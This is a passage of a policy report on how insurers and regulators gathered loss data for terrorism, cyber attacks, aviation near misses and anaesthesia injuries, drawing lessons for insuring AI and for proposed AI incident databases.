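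The losses in any one place depend partly on the time of day, because people move around. The 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles struck at night, when few people were at work. When the modelling firm AIR simulated the same earthquake in the daytime, it estimated 433 deaths and $534 million in workers' compensation claims.

Many life insurers held only a billing address for each employer, the same problem that had confused property insurers after Hurricane Andrew, so one reinsurer used a commercial business directory to estimate how many staff each company had at each site. An industry database was considering adding a ZIP code for each insured person, and a reinsurance broker had to argue that it should be the ZIP code of the workplace, not the home.

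Better data could also make cover easier to buy. If a reinsurer knew only that an employer wanted life insurance for its executives, it had to assume they all sat in one building. One employer needed more than $1 billion of cover for a site with five buildings and at first could not get it. It then sent reinsurers an overhead plan showing how many people were in each building and how far apart the buildings were, and they provided the full amount.

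The government was slower to request data: Congress did not require the Treasury to collect it until 2015, and the first request, in 2016, was voluntary, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported. The annual data call has been compulsory since 2017. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) requires larger insurers to report payroll and property values for 26 metropolitan areas, the ZIP codes of their five largest accumulations inside those areas and the five largest outside, and their largest probable loss at one location. It includes a separate row for policies whose location the insurer does not know.

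The Treasury estimates that the form takes 90 hours to complete. An outside data firm collects the answers and passes them on in aggregated or anonymous form. State regulators have shared the data call since 2018. Insurers with less than $10 million of eligible premiums are exempt. In 2026 the response rate, measured by premiums, was at least 99.7% for larger insurers but may have been as low as 74% for small ones.

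### Drawing a circle when the frequency is unknown

Modelling firms tried to estimate how often terrorists would attack. AIR listed more than 300,000 possible targets and asked counter-terrorism experts how likely various groups were to attempt and complete an attack. Nobody could test these estimates against a long historical record, as modellers can with hurricanes. One actuary recalled that the government had warned of attacks on petrol stations, and he doubted that anyone had modelled such attacks.

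An insurer can avoid the question by assuming the attack happens. It chooses a type of attack and a location, draws a circle around the area of damage, and adds up everything it insures inside. The Treasury's 2026 scenario uses three rings around an explosion, with property damage of 100% within 100 metres, 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres.

Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $500 million in one event and has these policies around a city square:

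| Distance | Insured property | Damage | Property loss | Insured workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 m | $80 million | 100% | $80 million | 200 |
| 100–300 m | $200 million | 50% | $100 million | 600 |
| 300–500 m | $400 million | 25% | $100 million | 1,200 |
| Total | $680 million | – | $280 million | 2,000 |

If deaths and injuries cost an average of $200,000 for each worker in the circle, workers' compensation adds $400 million. The company has also sold $200,000 life policies to 500 of these workers. The Treasury scenario assumes that 40% of workers in the circle die, which would mean 200 life claims, or $40 million. Each department's loss is below $500 million, but the company's total is $720 million.

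The insurer then moves the circle to other places to find where its loss would be largest. It can also work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept to set a limit for each building. For example, a life reinsurer that is willing to lose $50 million and expects to pay 70% of the cover in a destroyed building can insure about $70 million there.

The federal backstop would reduce the company's loss in the example. It applies to the property and workers' compensation claims, which total $680 million, but not to life insurance. If the company had $2 billion of eligible premiums the year before, it pays the first $400 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $280 million, or $224 million. The company is left with $456 million of these claims and $40 million of life claims, for a total of $496 million, just under its limit.

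Insurers can use the circle to estimate the size of a loss, but they can't calculate a price from it without knowing how often such losses occur. They still charge for terrorism cover, and collected about $64.1 billion for it from 2003 to 2025, excluding captives, which insure their own parent companies. That is a little more than September 11 cost in 2024 dollars. The record isn't enough to determine whether they charged too much or too little.

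### The dispute over the backstop

The case against the backstop is that the government charges nothing for it in advance, so insurers have less reason to limit concentrations of risk or buy private reinsurance. The U.S. Treasury concedes part of this, since it expects that workers' compensation premiums would probably be higher without the programme.

Taxpayers may still get their money back. After a loss like the one in the example, the government would have to recover 140% of its spending, or about $314 million, through surcharges on commercial insurance. Every policyholder in the eligible lines would pay the surcharge, including those who had declined terrorism cover. Any subsidy would therefore go mainly from businesses in less crowded places to those in crowded cities.

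Insurers argued in 2002 that they could not carry the risk alone. In mid-2001 US property and casualty insurers had $298 billion of surplus to cover all unexpected losses, while the investor Warren Buffett estimated that a nuclear attack could cost insurers up to $1 trillion. Before the Act was due to expire in 2014, Dworsky and Dixon warned in the RAND study *The Impact on Workers' Compensation Insurance Markets* that without it, insurers might refuse to cover employers with many staff in one place.

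Life insurance offers a rough test of how the backstop affected insurers' incentives, because Congress left it out of the programme. In a survey of 28 life insurers reported in June 2003, fewer than half were actively managing concentrations of risk. Workers' compensation insurers, who had the backstop, were already modelling individual buildings. So a backstop does not necessarily make insurers careless, although workers' compensation insurers also had more to fear because they could not exclude terrorism. Some life insurers were going without catastrophe cover in the hope that prices would fall or the government would step in. The hope of government help may have made them less cautious, even though the government had not promised any.

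The Treasury says it has found nothing in the programme that discourages insurers from offering cover. That does not settle whether the programme discourages them from limiting how much risk they insure in one place. Many commenters on the Treasury's 2026 review benefit from the programme, including the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents commercial policyholders. The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

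The backstop's design also affected what the government knew. Florida's hurricane fund needed building records from the start to calculate its charges. The terrorism programme set no such charges, and it ran for more than a decade before the law required any data on where the risk was.

### Buildings have addresses, models have users

Deliberate misuse of AI has no stable frequency either. Attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve, so last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's. An insurer can still assume, for example, that attackers take control of a widely used coding agent for a day, and add up the policies it has sold to customers who run that agent. It should include all types of policy, since one AI failure could lead to cyber, professional and directors' liability claims at the same time.

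The circle works only for AI's hardware. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) warns that developers are building data centres in clusters, with several sites within about 20 miles of each other, so one regional disaster could hit them all. Software failures do not weaken with distance. Two neighbouring firms may use different models, while thousands of firms in different countries depend on the same one. For software failures, the insurer needs a list of which firms use which models.

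The Treasury's 2026 scenario combines an explosion among data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack that disables a large cloud provider across the United States. For the cloud failure, the Treasury replaced the rings with a timetable in which a quarter of services return after 18 hours, half after 36, three-quarters after three days and all after a week. Insurers estimated about $12.9 billion of cyber losses, compared with about $1.6 billion of property and workers' compensation losses.

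The Treasury told each insurer to pick the cloud provider whose failure would cause it the largest loss, so the total cyber figure may combine failures at different providers and is not a forecast for any single outage. The Treasury also can't check these choices against its own data, because the form collects premiums, limits and policyholder size for cyber insurance, but not which cloud provider each policyholder uses.

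## Cyber insurance, a market that grew without shared data

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, malicious software and computer failures. Insurers sold the first narrow policies in the late 1990s, and worldwide premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks each pushed insurers to collect specific data they had lacked. Cyber insurers also had a large, unexpected loss in 2017 but still have no shared record of how often attacks succeed, what they cost and which defences failed. The market grew without one, and people who study AI insurance disagree about what that means.

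### What data existed at each stage

When the first cyber insurance policies appeared, companies rarely had to tell anyone about an attack, and most kept quiet. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to report thefts of residents' personal data. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the growth of cyber insurance to that law. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. The paper cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detection and forensic work and $170,000 for notifying people.

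The reporting law also gave insurers data they could use to set prices. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that most early cyber policies covered only data breaches because insurers had at least some figures for those. Nobody had comparable figures for espionage or for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Insurers gradually extended their policies to these other attacks and built up their own claims records. Even data on total US cyber premiums go back only to 2015, according to *Best's Market Segment Report* (2025) from AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers.

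Past claims turned out to be a poor guide to future ones. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, gives consistent figures in its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). US insurers' cyber premiums rose from $2.8 billion to $7.3 billion between 2020 and 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly. Most of that growth came from higher prices, as the average premium per policy rose from about $690 to about $1,860.

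The US market has barely grown since. Premiums were $7.5 billion in 2025, and AM Best attributes most of that year's increase to one insurer moving business into the country (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*, 2026). The loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums, was 53%. Prices fell for an eighth straight quarter in early 2026 (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, 2026).

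Regulators now collect insurers' totals for claims, policies, premiums, losses and legal costs. In 2024 US insurers reported nearly 50,000 claims on about 4.4 million policies, and they paid on about a quarter of the claims they closed. These totals don't show what caused a claim, what defences the customer had or which software supplier was involved.

The NAIC added a breakdown by state with the 2024 filings, but it probably reflects where insurers are legally based, not where their customers are. Delaware has the largest premium total, North Dakota's is almost as large as New York's, and California is not in the top 20.

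### NotPetya

In June 2017 hackers used a backdoor in M.E.Doc, a program for sending tax and financial information to the Ukrainian government, to spread malware later called NotPetya. It encrypted victims' data and demanded a ransom. Merck, the American drug maker, had M.E.Doc on its network. The malware infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023). It eventually reached more than 40,000 machines across 64 countries.

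Before NotPetya, malware had done billions of dollars of damage, but insurers had paid for little of it. Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?* lists a dozen major attacks from 1999 to 2017. Mydoom, in 2004, did $38 billion of economic damage, compared with NotPetya's $10 billion. Only WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017, caused insurers significant direct losses, and WannaCry cost them just $50 million to $60 million out of $4 billion of damage. An insurer that applied WannaCry's ratio to an attack of NotPetya's size would have expected the industry to lose about $140 million. The industry lost more than $3 billion, which was more than US insurers collected in cyber premiums in 2019.

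Property policies were the main reason the loss was so large. The trade publication Artemis put the insured total at about $3.3 billion, including roughly $2 billion from Merck. Only $250 million of Merck's share came from its cyber policy. The other $1.75 billion was silent cover in its "all risks" property policies, which pay for any cause of loss they do not exclude. That figure looks like an upper bound, because it equals the combined limits of those policies reported by United Policyholders, a consumer group. The losses disputed in court were just over $1.4 billion.

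Property Claim Services, which estimates insured disaster losses for the industry, began tracking cyber events in September 2017 but counted only policies that covered cyber explicitly. It therefore missed "silent" cyber losses, which fell under other policies. Its first estimate for Merck was $275 million, according to Artemis' *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*. That was close to what Merck's cyber policy paid, but the claims on its property policies were potentially seven times as large.

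To find this accumulation in advance, an insurer would have needed to know which customers ran M.E.Doc, and a map of their locations would not have shown this. Underwriters of American drug companies had little reason to ask about Ukrainian tax software. Even with a complete list of M.E.Doc users, an insurer could not have estimated Merck's loss without knowing how easily malware could spread from one Merck computer to the other 40,000.

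### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck notified the 26 insurers in its property programme. Most replied that they might refuse to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). Kroll, a consultant working for the insurers, had concluded that Russia probably orchestrated the attack.

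Merck sued and won in a New Jersey trial court in 2021. The judge thought it critical that the exclusion did not mention cyberattacks, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's commentary *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023). Insurers had known about such attacks and could have changed the wording.

An appeals court upheld the result on 1 May 2023 in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company*. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether a government or a private group was behind it, so Kroll's evidence about Russia made no difference. Many insurers had settled by then, but eight were still disputing $699 million of claims. They settled in early 2024, a few days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024). The parties kept the terms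 private, so the final cost to insurers of the best-known cyber loss is still not public.

### Lloyd's ends silent cyber cover

In 2019, while the Merck case was in the courts, Lloyd's of London ordered insurers in its market to state clearly whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains. The requirement applied to property policies from 2020, and to other types of insurance in stages after that.

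Customers could then see whether they needed separate cyber cover, and insurers that chose to include it had a reason to charge for it. The order also made cyber loss data easier to collect, though it did not require anyone to share it. When a policy covers cyber explicitly, an insurer can label the premium and the claims as cyber from the start.

Lloyd's later tightened the rules for dedicated cyber policies too, asking insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks. James Burns of the cyber insurer CFC defended the change in remarks quoted in United Policyholders' *Merck’s $1.4 billion cyberattack claim*. He argued that the new wording applied only to attacks catastrophic enough to stop a country from functioning, and that American victims of NotPetya should have had clear cover. Burns sells these policies, and no court had tested the wording when he wrote. The exclusion also requires someone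 to establish which government was behind an attack, a question the New Jersey court avoided.

Trout and colleagues want regulators to issue an AI version of the first order. They suggest that Lloyd's and Britain's insurance regulator set a date for ending silent AI cover, and that US state regulators collect the number of AI policies, their premiums and their loss ratios. The cyber figures show how little can be learned from such totals, but US regulators lacked even those for about the first 15 years of the cyber insurance market.

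### Attempts to pool the data

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts to find out why the cyber insurance market was growing so slowly. Officials hoped that insurers would do much of a regulator's work by learning from claims which defences worked and offering discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff say that both government and industry thought insurers were better placed than any public agency to collect the data.

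Public bodies and insurers have since tried several ways of gathering it:

| Scheme | Who reports | What it collects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security repository, proposed in 2015 | Any company, anonymously | Type of incident, causes, failed defences, costs | Never opened |
| State regulators' annual returns | US insurers | Premiums, policies, claims, losses | In use, as totals |
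| CyberAcuView, founded in 2021 | Member insurers | Members' claims data | In use, mainly for members |
| Federal reporting law of 2022 | Critical infrastructure companies | Serious incidents and ransom payments | Not yet in force |

The Homeland Security repository, which never got beyond working papers, would have been the most useful of these for pricing because it would have linked the cost of an incident to its cause and to the defences that failed. But reporting was to be voluntary, and companies would have had to trust that nobody could identify them from an unusual incident.

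Seven large insurers formed CyberAcuView after the surge in ransomware claims. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar shared database for AI that would combine policyholders' data with public reports. The public reports would help because an insurers' pool cannot include incidents at uninsured companies and often misses losses below the deductible.

Reinsurers already pool cyber data informally by combining claims and underwriting data from many insurers. Insurers passed roughly 50–65% of worldwide cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, according to research cited by the NAIC, and five reinsurers write about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market. A handful of companies may therefore hold some of the best cyber loss data, with no duty to publish it.

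After the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It will require companies in critical sectors to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. A shutdown of its parent department added to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

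The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA. Companies have objected to the number of businesses covered, the range of reportable incidents, the record-keeping and the overlap with other reporting rules. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that nobody outside government can tell how far CISA has met these objections, because the final text is not public.

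In November 2026 CISA also improved its existing form, which most companies use voluntarily. The form now separates malware, social engineering (tricking staff), hacking and insider threats, and it describes attackers' actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of their methods. CISA hopes better data will help it link attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. That could also help insurers if CISA publishes enough of what it finds.

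### Why companies keep losses to themselves

Fear of lawsuits affects even insurers' records of their own claims. After an attack, an insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because the victim's customers might use the information in court. The insurer can then pay a claim without learning whether the defences it required had failed. Companies also worry about their reputation and regulators.

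Legal protection can reduce this fear. CISA can already shield voluntary reports from public disclosure, and the 2022 law bars the use of a company's report as evidence against it. Neither protection covers everything the company writes during its own investigation.

Claims data are also a competitive asset for insurers, and pooling them helps small insurers much more than large ones. Suppose one large insurer has 10,000 cyber policies and ten small ones have 1,000 each, and 1% of policyholders make a claim each year. The large insurer expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of about 10, so its estimate of the claim rate is typically off by about 10%. A small insurer expects 10 claims, and its estimate is typically off by about 31%. If they all pool their data, they expect 200 claims in total, and the typical error falls to about 7% for everyone. The small insurers' estimates become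 more than four times as precise, while the large insurer gains little and loses its advantage over ten rivals.

The example assumes that claims are independent and that the rate stays the same. Neither assumption held for ransomware, and pooling more data from calmer years would not have solved that problem. If AI claims data go out of date as quickly as Trout and colleagues expect, a large insurer gives up less by sharing them, but the pool must also collect and release data quickly to be worth joining.

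Antitrust law is a weaker reason to withhold data. Competitors that exchange information risk being accused of fixing prices, but the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. The Insurance Services Office has long pooled claims for other kinds of insurance. A neutral body that collects past losses and publishes only totals should be fairly safe. The exemption is for insurers, so it would not cover AI developers that wanted to compare their failures.

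Even a company with no legal worries has little to gain from reporting, because it does the paperwork and takes the risk while most of the benefit goes to others. Chris Butera, a CISA official, argues for reporting by saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (quoted by Mascellino). That benefit to others is also why voluntary schemes struggle, since each company is better off if the others report and it does not.

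### What cyber insurance predicts for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers helped companies pay for cyberattacks but did little to prevent them. Insurers mostly assess applicants with questionnaires. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it's switched off on some old accounts. Because insurers can't easily check these answers, they set most premiums by revenue and sector, and a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the same way. They want governments to require reports of AI harms, as well as audits and tests, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

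Others give insurers more credit. CSIS says that underwriters' demands determined companies' security practices while Congress debated legislation. An article in Tech Policy Press credits insurers' caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. There is also some evidence of better defences. The average ransom payment by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024, which the NAIC report attributes to improved controls and negotiation. But the number of US cyber claims rose by almost 40% that year, and companies had reasons to improve their security even without insurers' demands.

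To find out which demands work, researchers would need to compare losses at similar companies with and without a given defence, but lawyers often keep that information out of the files. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore have a strong case that insurers don't know which of their demands work, though this doesn't show that the demands failed. CSIS agrees that the market matured without a way to verify customers' controls.

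Compulsory reporting, their proposed remedy, also has a mixed record. California's law shows that it can produce data insurers will use, but it can take years to begin. In October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff expected reporting under the 2022 law to start the following year, yet the rule was still under review in November 2026. They also point out that attackers change their tactics, so earlier reporting would not necessarily have predicted the ransomware surge, though it might have shown sooner which defences were failing.

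The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a thriving business worth $16.6 billion "in the U.S. alone". They expect insurers to meet the need for AI cover, as they have for other new liabilities.

Abraham and Sharkey's figure of $16.6 billion is too high for the United States and seems to be for the whole world. The NAIC counted $9.1 billion of US premiums in 2024, including those collected by foreign insurers. Their argument still holds, since a $9 billion market is large and US insurers have stayed profitable. But CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster than that.

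Abraham and Sharkey predict that companies will be able to buy AI insurance, while Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that buying it will make AI safer. These views are largely compatible, since Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing by size and sector may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Both pairs also think that some AI risks will be easier to insure than others. Abraham and Sharkey would treat bodily injury and property damage separately from other liability, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage well with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be common enough to provide useful statistics.

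Neither argument shows whether the market could pay for a cyber catastrophe. NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage, more than US insurers collected in cyber premiums in 2025. Insurers have responded by capping their cover and excluding some of the worst attacks, which protects them but leaves their customers to bear the uncovered losses. Years of profit are weak evidence that the remaining cover is sound, since Florida's home insurers also had a long quiet period before Hurricane Andrew.

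## Near-miss reports in aviation and pooled claims in anaesthesia

Cyber insurers' data has been held back by a reluctance to share information about losses, which aviation and anaesthesia found ways around. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA in return for protection from penalties. In the mid-1980s, anaesthesiologists began studying the malpractice files of competing insurers. Two proposals from 2026 would copy the aviation system for AI.

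### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller had cleared it for the approach, and the crew thought this allowed them to go down to 1,800 feet, but that altitude applied only to a later part of the route. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts.

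Six weeks earlier another crew, from an airline NASA identifies as United, had made the same mistake in the same place. The weather was good and the crew could see the mountain, according to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting. United learned of the near miss through an anonymous safety programme and notified its own crews, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

There had been other warnings. For several years, various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase "cleared for the approach", according to the official accident report, as quoted in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

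The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended a national reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, launched one in April 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and it recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", in words quoted by AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore agreed to pay NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

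In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 108 responses from the FAA and others, with action under way on 70 of them.

### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report about anything from a confusing chart to a near collision. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual volume as more than 10,000 reports a month and the total since 1976 as over 2.3 million. February 2026 was a slower month, with 8,846 reports. Pilots filed 69% of that month's reports, flight attendants 15%, and controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together less than 9%.

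Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report describes a hazard that someone should fix, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can act on it, such as an airport or the FAA. ASRS can't order a fix. After one alert about a taxiway at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one.

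A strip at the top of the form has the filer's name and contact details, so analysts can telephone the filer with questions until NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and later destroys the original report. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still on them.

The strip matters because it can save a pilot's licence. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can't ask NASA for her report or use it against her, but it can open a case based on what the controller saw. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

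- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Less than 20% of the reports sent to ASRS enter its public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Analysts choose which reports to study in full, combine several reports of the same event into one record, and add standard codes to the filer's account. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

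NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical stages of flight, and to the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why NASA warns against using the counts

NASA attaches a warning to the data it releases. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 records on drones, NASA explains that ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but that these may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One area may also appear to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots know more about ASRS.

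NASA says the number of reports can serve as a minimum count of events. If 881 reports describe aircraft off course, at least 881 such events probably happened. Even this minimum is uncertain, because two pilots can report the same event and nobody investigates most reports to confirm them. The FAA advises against using the data for trends at all, but considers them very effective for finding hazards.

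Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. By 2023 they had recovered to 106,087, and NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flights or more mistakes would also have raised the total.

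A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to a separate scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, and the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer employees might be taking part (AIN, 2025).

### Reading other insurers' claims

Anaesthesiologists had a financial reason to study their mistakes. They were 3% of the doctors insured for malpractice but accounted for 11% of the money paid out, according to OpenAnesthesia, an educational site. That is about four times as much per doctor as for other insured doctors. They hoped that fewer injuries would lower their premiums, which were among the highest in medicine.

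Serious injuries under anaesthesia were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from its own cases. Insurers had already collected cases from many hospitals, so the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) went to them for data. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes the start of this Closed Claims Project. The claim files came from doctor-owned insurers and one large commercial company, St. Paul Fire and Marine. APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* reported that about 30 insurers eventually contributed and the database grew to nearly 3,000 claims.

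A typical file held the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from staff, expert reviews, summaries of testimony and the amount paid. A practising anaesthesiologist read each file and completed a standard summary that left out names. The project used only closed claims, which had been dropped, settled or decided in court. Because these disputes were over, the project avoided much of the difficulty that cyber insurers face, and its evidence covered both what went wrong and what it cost.

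The main finding came in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990). Of 1,541 claims, 522 involved breathing problems, more than any other type of injury. In 85% of these the patient died or suffered brain damage, and the median payment was $200,000. Three causes accounted for about three-quarters of them:

| Cause | Claims | Share of breathing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Too little air reaching the lungs | 196 | 38% |
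| Breathing tube placed in the gullet by mistake | 94 | 18% |
| Difficulty inserting the tube into the windpipe | 87 | 17% |

Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the breathing injuries. Two particularly relevant devices were the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through a finger clip, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and quickly shows whether the tube is in the wrong place. A 2007 review, *Closed claims studies in anesthesia*, credits these findings and others with bringing both devices into practice standards.

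### What happened to deaths and premiums

Deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000 after new safety measures, according to figures in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research. The review notes that the source of these figures gave no evidence of statistical significance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthesiologists' liability premiums were also lower, after inflation, than they had been 20 years earlier. But liability insurance in general was unusually expensive in the mid-1980s, so some of that drop would probably have happened without the safety measures.

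Trout and colleagues write that the pooled data led to practices that helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. The dates suggest the project's contribution was limited. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in October 1986, when the project was just starting, and the breathing study appeared almost four years later. The project may have contributed more to later changes, such as the society's requirement for pulse oximetry from 1990.

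Other efforts were already under way. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* reports that malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthesiologists rose quickly in the 1980s, and that an investigation found continuous monitoring could have prevented most of the problems. Harvard's hospitals responded by writing monitoring guidelines, which the national society adopted. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* also mentions a study of anaesthesia errors from the late 1970s, a 1982 television documentary that warned of 6,000 deaths or brain injuries, and the creation of the patient safety foundation. Monitoring devices were also improving.

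The claims data give a rough upper limit on what better monitoring of breathing could have achieved. If it had prevented every injury that the reviewers thought it could, there would have been about 376 fewer claims out of 1,541, or roughly a quarter. Anaesthesia deaths reportedly fell by 95%, which monitoring alone could explain only if nearly all of those deaths had come from preventable breathing problems.

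Trials haven't settled whether pulse oximeters save lives. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which oximeters cut episodes of low blood oxygen by 33–67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Deaths are too rare for trials of this size to rule out a benefit. A trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one death in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

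The project's own data can't fill the gap, because they contain claims but not the number of operations, so nobody can calculate a death rate from them. Injuries also took an average of five years to enter the database, according to APSF (2001). That delay was tolerable for anaesthesia, where a patient's need for oxygen doesn't change. But if AI agents kept improving at their recent pace, the length of task they can finish would double 15 times in five years, and many closed claims would describe systems that nobody uses any more.

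### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

United's warning did not go beyond the company. In the nuclear industry, a similar warning reached both the manufacturer and the regulator, but not the operators who needed it.

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Pressure fell, but a gauge showed the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Luckily, the reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

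Both the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned in an internal memo that the same events at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when it was safe to reduce the emergency cooling. Colleagues raised a technical objection, and the company left the question unresolved for more than a year.

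On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the same signs and cut back the cooling. This reactor had been running at 97% power, the valve leaked for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

A reporting system like ASRS might have helped, because someone outside the manufacturer could have sent the alert. But more reports alone would have made little difference, since the right people already had a correct analysis of the danger. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which studies events at each plant and passes the lessons to the others.

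Aviation still has trouble using its data. In March 2026 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach for analyzing runway incursion data". A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway and should not be. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reported the finding and a rise in the most serious incursions, from nine in the 2024 fiscal year to about 13.

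### Proposals for an AI database at NIST

Trout and colleagues want the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents modelled on ASRS. They would also require companies to disclose severe incidents. CSIS proposes a "two-track" database at NIST, also modelled on ASRS, and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations.

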